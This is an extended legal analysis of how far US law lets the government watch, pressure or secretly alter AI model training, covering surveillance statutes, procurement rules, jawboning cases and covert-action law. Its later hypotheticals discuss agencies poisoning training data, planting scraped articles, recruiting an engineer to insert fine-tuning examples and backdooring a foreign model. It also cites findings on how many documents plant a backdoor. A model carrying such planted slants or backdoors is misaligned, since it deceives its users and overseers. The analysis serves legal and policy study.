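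Section 702 covers only a small part of training, because officials must target particular foreigners abroad and seek foreign intelligence. They could collect a foreign official's conversations even if the developer had also put them in its training data. Collecting the whole dataset, the code or the weights would be much harder to justify, because these are not a target's communications.

An order to alter a model would be even harder to justify. The government can demand help only to collect information, and the company must provide that help with "a minimum of interference" to its services. In 2003 a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the ordinary wiretap law. It held that the FBI had interfered too much by using a car's built-in assistance system to eavesdrop on the people inside, because this stopped the system from working properly for the driver. A secret change that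 made a chatbot less useful or honest would raise a similar objection.

The 2024 law set section 702 to expire in April 2026, so new authorisations after that date require a further extension by Congress. If the section lapses, surveillance already authorised can continue for up to a year, because FISA keeps existing authorisations and directives in effect until they expire.

### Is training protected speech?

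Even if a statute allowed the government to order retraining, a developer could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a constitution it has published, and could argue that choosing a model's values is like deciding what a newspaper will print.

The best support for this is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate content. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide whether this is also true of a feed that merely responds to users' behaviour.

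Several justices had doubts about AI in particular. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the answer might be different if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what was hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, questioned whether an algorithm's decisions are expressive when even its creators cannot explain them.

That objection has some force against treating each of a model's answers as the developer's speech, because developers do not know in advance what their models will say and often regret what they do say. Peter Salib made a similar argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

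There are good replies. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects AI output, partly because users have their own right to receive information. A developer can also argue that, although it did not choose each answer, it chose the values behind them. When Anthropic writes down a principle and trains Claude on it, people have deliberately decided what the model should express.

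The Anthropic rulings don't settle the question, because neither court's First Amendment ruling depended on whether training is speech. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's statements to officials and the public about its limits, and the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term.

A developer's free-speech argument would probably be strongest against an order to make a model favour a politician or endorse a policy, because the government would be dictating a viewpoint. If the government ordered Anthropic to train away Claude's objections to autonomous weapons, Anthropic could similarly argue that the government was dictating values, but the government would say it only wanted a working tool. An order to fix a security flaw would raise much weaker speech concerns.

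An order to let the government observe training is also easier to defend than an order to retrain a model. Courts often allow the government to require businesses to disclose facts, and a confidential report on how much computing power a training run used does not make the developer endorse anything. A demand to explain how the developer decided which political views a model should express would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because officials could use the answer to pressure the developer.

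### Bills that would give clearer access

Congress could settle much of the uncertainty about the government's power to observe training by passing a law written for AI. The closest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On request, developers would have to give the department code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model.

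The bill would bar developers from releasing a covered model without complying, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Compliance would give officials access to far more of the training pipeline than the voluntary testing agreements are known to give. The bill would not expressly let officials rewrite a model's training, but a developer might change a model to avoid trouble with a department that had examined the model's weights.

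The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act would create a much narrower right for private parties and give the government no general power to inspect training data. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could subpoena records showing whether it had.

Developers might also claim compensation if a law required them to hand over weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for taking. But it found no taking where a company submitted data to get a product approved, knowing how the government might use or disclose it. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of owing compensation by telling developers in advance what they must submit before releasing a model, who may see it, and how officials may use it.

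## Can a government shape a model through contracts and pressure?

A government that can't order a developer to retrain a model can still refuse to buy the model, or request a change without saying what will happen if the company declines. US agencies now buy language models under rules about how developers train them. The First Amendment forbids officials from threatening a company into suppressing speech, but it is hard to prove that a threat changed a model.

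### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second requires models to be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally "encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

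A vendor can meet the order's duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore argue that it may sell the government a model with a slant only if it declares the slant openly. To that extent, the order prohibits covert influence by developers.

It is less neutral about what counts as ideology. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer deciding which answers about racism to reward in training therefore knows that the government minds mistakes in favor of these concepts more than mistakes against them.

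Trump's order applies only to purchasing and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A vendor could comply by giving agencies a version with its own instructions or extra fine-tuning. But if maintaining one model for everyone is cheaper, the vendor may change the public model too, and the order does not require it to disclose the change to the public. There appears to be no public example of a developer making such a change.

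### What vendors must disclose

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued instructions for carrying out the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things whenever they seek to buy a language model:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
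- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training process, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report output that breaks the principles.

If its planned use calls for more information, an agency may request details of training that affect factual accuracy, the types of output that filters block, and any training done outside the United States. It can also ask about changes made to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal government, which would include California and China. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

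Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A model card would be a poor defence against a secret loyalty, since a developer that had planted the loyalty would leave it off the card. The memo also exempts national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use. In August 2025 it made products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic available across the government, and a GSA official said it was looking for "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The GSA then spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for language models.

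In March, soon after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies, but it explicitly did not require retraining or any change to the weights. A vendor could have removed its filters and instructions, but refusals the model had learned in training might have remained.

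GSA's June draft dropped the ban on refusals, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. But the draft made the neutrality rule stricter. Contractors could not embed ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning" or other methods, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

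The final clause took effect on 19 October and is much milder. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced the neutrality rule with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The duty still covers training, but a vendor no longer has to guarantee the result.

The final clause also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. BSA, a software industry group, had asked GSA to drop the requirement or limit it to changes a foreign government specifically requested. Under the final wording, a developer that retrained a model to comply with European law would probably have to disclose the change.

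| What the government learns | Source of the duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Basic documents about the model | OMB memo | When an agency seeks bids |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign regulations | OMB memo | Only if the agency asks |
| Changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements | GSA clause | After the contractor has made reasonable checks |
| A plan to add or replace a model | GSA clause | 30 days beforehand |
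| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | GSA clause | Within seven days |
| Changes made at a US federal agency's request | No specific duty | – |

The last row shows the most important gap. Suppose the White House quietly persuaded a developer to make its model more favorable to a policy. A department that bought the model would have no specific right to learn who had asked for the change. The developer might have to report that the model had become more biased, but only if the developer itself judged that it had.

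A contractor also can't disclose a change it doesn't know about. In June, GSA asked for comments on foreign owners who might "covertly affect" a model without any change in the company that holds the contract. Supplier checks may uncover a foreign owner but are unlikely to uncover poisoned training data.

GSA can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the vendor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. A cautious vendor might therefore train its model to avoid any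 subject that could annoy the current administration.

### Who must approve a change?

Trump set separate rules for military and intelligence systems on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" such a system without the government's "knowledge and approval".

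There is good reason for this rule, because an update can break a system that soldiers rely on and is also an obvious way to deliver a backdoor. A contract can make an unapproved change a breach, but it can't remove a company's technical ability to change a model it hosts. An agency that wants more certainty would have to run its own copy.

The rule covers the system that personnel use, not everything the vendor makes. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* similarly describes it as applying to a "fielded system". How far it affects the public therefore depends on how the agency gets its model:

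- If the agency has a separate copy on a classified network, the developer needs approval to change that copy but can change the public model freely.
- If the agency and the public use the same hosted model, the developer needs approval for any material change, unless it keeps the old version running for the agency.
- If the developer is training a new model that no agency uses yet, the rule does not apply. A developer that hopes to sell the model to the Pentagon may still ask officials what they want.

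Developers should usually be able to keep an old version running, because they often release new models instead of altering old ones. This could be expensive, though, and if a developer could not afford a second version, officials would have something close to a veto over changes to a shared model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the rule more broadly than the memorandum. It refers to "prior approval" and omits the word "materially", so under that description even a minor fix could need permission.

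The same memorandum forbids the national security agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech" or "embed ideological bias". As written, this is compatible with the rule giving officials control over changes, because it only limits how they may use that control. For example, officials could reject an update because it made a model worse at translation, but not because it removed a bias they liked.

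In practice, the officials who approve changes would also judge whether a model was biased, and the memorandum does not define ideological bias. It requires every system to have "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives. An official could easily describe a political preference as a mission objective.

The penalties are also one-sided. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials could also try to use this requirement against a company whose model they considered biased. Nobody can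 sue to enforce the memorandum against the government, so a company asked to add a slant would need another legal ground to resist.

The US Constitution may limit the government's power to shape a model through contracts. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, for the American groups that had sued, a law requiring groups fighting HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for federal money. The Court held that the government can decide what its programme will fund, but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

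By that reasoning, the Pentagon could buy a model that declines to discuss politics. It would have much more trouble defending a contract that required the developer to give its public model the same political views. The developer would still have to persuade a court that training a model is expression, a question no court has settled.

### What section 6603(b) does

Congress dealt with viewpoints more directly in section 6603 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. It adds two subsections to an earlier intelligence law. One requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to public models hosted in classified environments. The other requires standards for testing models, including for "fairness" and "appropriateness".

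Under Section 6603(b), nothing in those two subsections "shall be construed" to authorise an intelligence officer to direct a vendor to "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". This is a rule of construction, which governs how officials and courts read a law. The summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, mistakenly calls it a prohibition.

A statement that a provision does not authorize something is weaker than a prohibition. If a lease says that a parking space does not entitle the tenant to keep a boat, the tenant cannot rely on the parking clause, but another clause may allow boats. A ban on boats would exclude that possibility. Congress could have prohibited intelligence officers from directing a vendor to favour a viewpoint, but it did not.

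If an intelligence officer tells a vendor to retrain its model to support the government's position on a treaty, and cites the duty to test for fairness as authority, section 6603(b) defeats that argument. If the officer instead cites a contract or a different statute, section 6603(b) doesn't apply, and the vendor has to ask whether that source gives the officer the power. The provision still has some value, because agencies generally need legal authority to act, and it rules out one possible source.

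Its wording also covers only officers who "direct" a vendor, which may not include those who ask or offer money. It does not mention an agency altering a model without the vendor's knowledge, or a backdoor that favours no viewpoint, and it does not apply to agencies outside the intelligence community. NSPM-11 does prohibit embedding bias, but a president can revoke that prohibition at any time.

### When does a request become a threat?

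Officials don't need a contract to criticise a model or urge its developer to change it. The First Amendment problem begins when they use the government's power to make the company suppress speech.

The leading early case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited to see what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and their publishers sued. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that it had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

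The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the NRA's case could proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

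To decide whether an official's pressure was coercive, lower courts often consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. None is decisive, and a polite request from an official who can block a product may be more coercive than a furious speech from one without that power.

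Officials have already pressured AI companies over chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. A company could plausibly see this as a threat, because an attorney general can sue under that law. Bailey could reply that misleading answers are a legitimate subject for a consumer investigation.

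### Why it is hard to prove

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake in a dispute needed to sue. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

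The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had restricted similar material before officials contacted them. Each plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction to a particular official's conduct. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show that government pressure would probably harm them again soon. The Court rejected a general claim that users had lost the chance to hear others, because a listener needs a concrete connection to the speaker.

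These requirements would be even harder to meet for AI training. A social media user at least knows that a post has disappeared, but a writer seldom knows whether an essay was in a model's training data, let alone whether someone removed it. Developers constantly change their data for their own reasons, and the finished weights won't show that an official asked for one of those changes.

Congress can demand records that private plaintiffs may never obtain. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration because he wanted to know whether officials had pressured or worked with them to censor lawful speech through AI.

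The inquiry appears to have produced no public evidence linking a threat to a particular change in a model's training. In a September 2025 letter, Alphabet told the committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it to remove YouTube videos about Covid-19 that didn't break its rules, but that it had continued to develop and enforce its policies independently. The letter supports the claim that officials applied pressure, but leaves the effect of that pressure in doubt, which was also the difficulty in *Murthy*.

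A similar inquiry into the current administration could be harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their communications with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. Several leading AI developers are federal contractors, so officials under investigation might help decide what Congress sees.

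### An official asks for different fine-tuning data

Suppose a senior Commerce Department official phones an AI laboratory, complains that its model is too critical of tariffs, and asks the laboratory to remove 2,000 fine-tuning examples based on economists' essays. Whether the request is legal depends largely on what else the official says and does.

| What the official adds | Likely answer |
|---|---|
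| A list of factual errors in the examples, and nothing about consequences | Persuasion. The laboratory can check the list and decide for itself. |
| "Fix this and your next model's review will go more smoothly." | Probably coercion. The department tests models and has used export controls to hold one company's models back, so the laboratory would reasonably hear a threat. |
| An offer to buy a separate version without the examples | Probably a lawful purchase, if the public model stays the same. |
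| Nothing, but the department restricted a rival's model last month | Uncertain. Context matters, but someone would have to connect that restriction to this request. |

The laboratory would have the best chance in court because it knows about the call and could show that it changed its data as a result. But it would have strong reasons not to sue a department that could delay its next release, unless the demand was worse than the likely retaliation.

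The economists could argue, like the publishers in *Bantam Books*, that an official had used a middleman to suppress their work. They would first have to discover that the laboratory had used their essays and then removed them from its training data. They would also have to show that the official caused the removal and that the removal counts as a legal injury. Users would struggle more, because their complaint would be that a model had become less informative, not that a particular speaker could no longer reach them.

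Even a plaintiff with proof might get little relief. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier law had not clearly established that her conduct was unconstitutional. Vullo was a state official, and suing a federal official for damages is even harder. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless Congress authorizes it. A court could order the official to stop, but this would not restore the examples to a model that the laboratory had already trained without them.

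If the laboratory removed the essays because it agreed with the official or wanted good relations with the administration, there would probably be no coercion. Users would get the same altered model as if the official had made a threat, and neither the OMB memo nor the GSA clause would specifically require the laboratory to disclose who had asked for the change.

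## May an intelligence agency alter or watch training in secret?

A developer can refuse an agency that uses contracts or pressure. If the agency acts in secret, any limits have to come from the rules on the agency itself. In the United States, an intelligence agency may secretly alter a foreign developer's model if the president approves and the agency follows the rules on covert action. It may secretly watch a foreign developer's training with fewer formalities. American developers have more protection, but the clearest rule protecting them is in an executive order, which a president can change.

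### The covert action statute

Congress first defined covert action in 1991, after the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s and used the money to support rebels in Nicaragua, without informing Congress. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) defines it as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government means to hide its role. The definition depends on where the agency wants to have an effect, not on where it acts, so altering a model in California to mislead a foreign ministry could be covert action.

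The president must approve the operation in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding can't approve something that has already happened. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and disclose whether any outsider, such as a company or a foreign spy service, will play a significant part. It can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, though this limit does not mention international law.

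No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has made the finding. The earlier statute required presidential approval only for the CIA's operations, as the Senate Intelligence Committee explained in 1991. The new statute covers every agency, including the NSA and the Pentagon.

The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. The reporting rules also cover cyber capabilities that an agency uses in a covert action (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may limit the report to the committees' leaders and the party leaders in each chamber. After 180 days, the president must give all committee members access to the finding or explain again why access has to stay limited.

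A president who gives the committees no advance notice of an operation must still inform them "in a timely fashion". President George H. W. Bush told them he expected this to mean within a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. The congressional negotiators who settled the final text in 1991 recorded that neither committee had ever accepted the claim. The committees can question an operation but cannot veto it, and the statute does not require anyone to tell the affected developer.

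### Secret operations that need no finding

The statute excludes activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, law enforcement and military activities. An agency that secretly changes a model, for example by planting a backdoor in one that people abroad use to write software, may therefore need a finding or not, depending on why it makes the change.

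| What the backdoor is for | Likely category | Finding needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a foreign ministry's systems fail during trade talks | Covert action | Yes |
| Letting the NSA read the ministry's files | Intelligence gathering | No |
| Weakening an army's air defences, on a US military commander's orders | Traditional military activity | No |
| Reading drug traffickers' messages for an FBI case | Traditional law enforcement | Probably not |

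The exception for intelligence gathering matters most because it can cover operations that change a product. The CIA weakened Crypto AG's machines to read other governments' messages, and a similar operation to gather intelligence through an AI model might not count as covert action today. The president would then not have to sign a finding, but the intelligence committees would still have a right to be told if the operation were a "significant anticipated intelligence activity".

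DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, explains how the military exception has grown. In 1991 Congress intended it to cover operations under a military commander, connected with actual or expected fighting in which the overall US role would be public. In 2018 it added clandestine military operations in cyberspace, even where there is no fighting. These operations may include "information operations", and the president or the defense secretary can approve them. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defense committees about the more serious cyber operations within 48 hours, but does not have to tell them beforehand.

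Congress made the change because the Pentagon could operate secretly on land and at sea but had struggled to get approval for cyber operations that it could not openly acknowledge. Members of Congress have complained that the Pentagon stretches its exception. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee objected that officials labelled secret intelligence work as military preparation "where the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist", and it made a similar complaint in 2016.

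Two operations that Reuters revealed in 2024 show that similar campaigns can be carried out under different legal authorities. In 2019 President Trump authorised the CIA to use fake online identities to turn Chinese opinion against China's government. The US military, acting under its own authority, used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Neither campaign appears to have targeted AI training, but a developer that collected social media posts could have included the campaigns' posts in its training data.

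### The ban on influencing Americans

No covert action may be "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". So an agency could not lawfully rely on a presidential finding to make chatbots praise the president to American voters, even if it also hoped to impress foreigners.

This ban applies only to covert action, which excludes traditional military activities. Read literally, it also doesn't cover an operation aimed only at Americans, because that would not be an attempt to influence conditions abroad. An agency would need other legal authority for such an operation and would struggle to find it. The CIA's founding statute, for example, denies it "internal security functions".

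Spending laws fill part of the gap. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, may not spend money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. Congress's annual spending acts place a similar limit on the rest of the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, treats material that hides its government source as covert propaganda.

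The State Department and US-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America have their own rule. Until 2013 they generally could not distribute at home what they produced for foreigners. Representative Adam Smith, arguing for repeal, said the law had stopped a Minneapolis radio station with many Somali-American listeners from replaying a Voice of America programme, according to The Nation's *US Officials Won't Say if a New Anti–Russia Propaganda Project Is Targeting Americans*. Officials still may not spend these organisations' funds to influence American opinion, but they need not avoid a form of communication merely because Americans may come across it. A Voice of America article could therefore lawfully enter an American model's training data, and it would carry its publisher's name unless a developer removed it.

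### What protects an American developer

*Executive Order 12333*, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the main rules for US intelligence agencies. It treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore get much of the same protection as American citizens.

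The most useful rule for them concerns undisclosed participation. Nobody acting for an intelligence agency may join or take part in an American organisation without telling "appropriate officials" there about that connection, unless the agency follows procedures that the attorney general has approved. The agency's head must also find that the secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. Even then, the agency may not use the person to influence what the organisation or its members do, except in a lawful FBI investigation or when the organisation is made up mainly of foreigners and appears to act for a foreign power.

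So an agency could in principle keep a secret source inside an American developer to watch training, but not to change it. Even then, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. Training a model in Texas is a domestic activity, so the NSA would need a better reason to monitor it than general interest in AI. It would have a stronger legal justification if it were following a foreign spy service that was trying to steal the model's weights.

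If the agency wanted to use a technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, such as breaking into the developer's servers, the attorney general would have to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and an ordinary American AI company is neither. The order also forbids agencies from asking others to do what the agencies may not do themselves, so the CIA could not have a contractor or an allied service do it instead.

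These protections are weaker than they look because the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A president can also amend it, possibly without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed Justice Department legal advice that a president may depart from an executive order without publicly changing it.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects companies as well as people. Breaking into a developer's servers to read its training logs would be a search, which normally requires a warrant. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when it claims a threat to national security, but the Court did not decide whether the same rule applies to foreign powers and their agents.

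The Fourth Amendment applies more clearly to watching training than to altering it. An agency that adds 500 documents to a dataset without reading anything has not obviously searched it. The developer could call this a seizure, which the Supreme Court has defined as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property, but no court seems to have applied that definition to training data. A foreign developer would usually have no Fourth Amendment claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad.

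### Does copying a model count as collecting its data?

Training data contains information about millions of Americans. Once an agency "collects" this information, Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it limit how long the agency can keep it, who can see it and how analysts can search it. When an agency acquires a model, whether these limits apply depends on whether it has also "collected" the training data.

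In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Feldman examines the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's interim guidance from November 2024 on whether an agency that acquires an AI model has also collected its training data. Under the guidance, the answer depends on whether the agency can access the data in its original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model, and whether it has the authority and intention to do so. An agency that buys an ordinary commercial model usually can't access the data in this way, so it has not collected it. Feldman thinks this is sensible because weights hold patterns the model learned, not a file on each person.

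The same reasoning would apply to secret observation. An agency that copied a developer's dataset would have collected the personal information in it, while one that copied only the weights probably would not have, even though the weights are more valuable. It would still have taken information about the developer, which is separately protected if the developer is American.

Feldman's main criticism concerns agencies that train models themselves. If an agency fine-tunes a model on intercepted messages that mention Americans, the guidance applies the existing rules on keeping, sharing and searching that information. Feldman argues that these rules make sense for a database but not for a model:

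- The Pentagon may keep some unreviewed information about Americans for only five years. If one document in the training data reached that limit, the agency might have to discard the whole model, since nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence.
- Anyone who used the model might need permission to see every document in its training data.
- Every prompt could count as a search of the training data, even though the model does not look up records.

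Feldman expects cautious agencies to avoid training their own models and buy commercial ones that they cannot properly inspect. Relying on commercial models would also give agencies a stronger interest in how developers train them. Feldman proposes exempting models that pass tests for memorised personal information and filter it out of their answers. Feldman also proposes new rules that distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

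The criticism of the old rules is convincing, but the proposed exemption has a weakness. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, as Feldman accepts. A filter protects people from an ordinary user of the model, but not from an agency that holds the weights and can remove the filter. The guidance has a similar weakness, because an agency that could extract records might avoid the rules if it does not intend to extract them.

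It is unclear whether the guidance is still in force. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security rescinded a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which may include this guidance.

### When government hacking is not a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a US law enforcement or intelligence agency.

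The exemption removes a criminal penalty but does not give an agency permission to hack anyone. That permission has to come from elsewhere, such as a presidential finding. This is slightly circular, because a finding can't authorise a breach of a federal statute, but hacking that a valid finding authorises might not breach the hacking statute. The most sensible reading is that the exemption protects an operation only if it satisfies every other legal limit, including the Constitution. Courts have said very little about this.

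### An agency plants text for an American developer to collect

Suppose the CIA wants Russian speakers to learn more from chatbots about corruption in the Russian government. It writes 500 accurate articles in Russian and publishes them under invented names on websites that it expects an American developer to scrape for training data.

This would be covert action, because the CIA wants to influence opinion abroad and hide its role. It would probably be lawful with a finding and notice to Congress. The developer collected the articles from the open web itself. The CIA has not entered the developer's premises or computers, and nobody has joined the company on the CIA's behalf, so the participation rule, the Fourth Amendment and the hacking law give the developer little protection.

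The main legal limit on the CIA depends on which audience it intends to influence. If it added English versions of its material to sway American voters, it would break the ban on influencing domestic public opinion. If it wrote only in Russian but the model repeated the material to Americans in English, the CIA could say it had not intended this.

An agency might not achieve much with 500 articles. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model, but Waight and colleagues used thousands to shift a model's political answers. An agency might therefore prefer to get its text into a smaller dataset through a company that supplies data to developers. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies contract with American companies without revealing their involvement, for authorised intelligence purposes. It does not let them do so to break other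 rules.

Running a fake data supplier would raise further problems, at least for the Pentagon. When Congress first let the Pentagon set up cover companies in 1991, the Senate Intelligence Committee stressed that the companies were meant to protect intelligence collection abroad. The Pentagon could not use them as cover for covert action, and it had to tell Americans who worked for them what the companies were for.

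### An agency recruits an employee of an American developer

Suppose the CIA persuades an engineer at an American developer to add examples to the fine-tuning data, so that the model gives poor advice to a hostile government's negotiators. The engineer tells no one at the company.

The CIA needs a finding because the aim is to influence conditions abroad. Executive Order 12333 also appears to forbid the plan, because the engineer is secretly acting for an agency to influence what the company does. The order covers anyone who joins "or otherwise participate[s]" in an organisation for an agency, so the CIA would have a weak argument if it replied that the engineer already worked there and did not join on its behalf.

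The CIA could try to avoid the rule by telling one "appropriate" official at the company, perhaps the head of security. Its participation would then count as disclosed, even though most of the company's leaders and all its customers would still know nothing about it. Alternatively, the president could approve a finding that departed from the executive order, although a finding can't override a statute.

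Statutes may not stop the plan either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the hacking law's main access provision merely by misusing files they have a right to open. Another provision covers deliberate damage, including impairing the integrity of data, and could apply to poisoned examples, but the law's exemption for intelligence activity might protect the operation. The Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade secret theft, also exempts otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies.

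The engineer would take a considerable personal risk. Courts have generally let a defendant rely on an official's request only if the official had real authority to approve the conduct. An engineer has no practical way to check whether a classified finding exists or covers the work. The company could also dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of contract.

So the law does not clearly rule out this operation, even though it means secretly using an employee against an American company. The strongest prohibition is an order issued by the president, who would have to approve the operation anyway.

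### An agency alters a foreign model that Americans also use

Suppose an agency breaks into a Chinese developer's systems and poisons its training data to make the next model discourage Chinese speakers from supporting an invasion of Taiwan. The developer then publishes the weights, and American companies build products on them.

The agency has a finding, and the foreign developer has no claim under Executive Order 12333 or the Fourth Amendment. Yet Americans are now using a model their own government has secretly slanted. If the slant appears in the model's English answers, it could affect what they think about a major question of US foreign policy.

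The ban covers only operations "intended to influence" Americans. A person can usually foresee a side effect without intending it. But lawyers sometimes treat a result as intended if the person was practically certain it would happen. On that reading, an agency that knew millions of Americans would use the model might break the ban. The narrower reading seems more likely, because Congress knew in 1991 that propaganda aimed abroad could reach Americans and still chose the word "intended".

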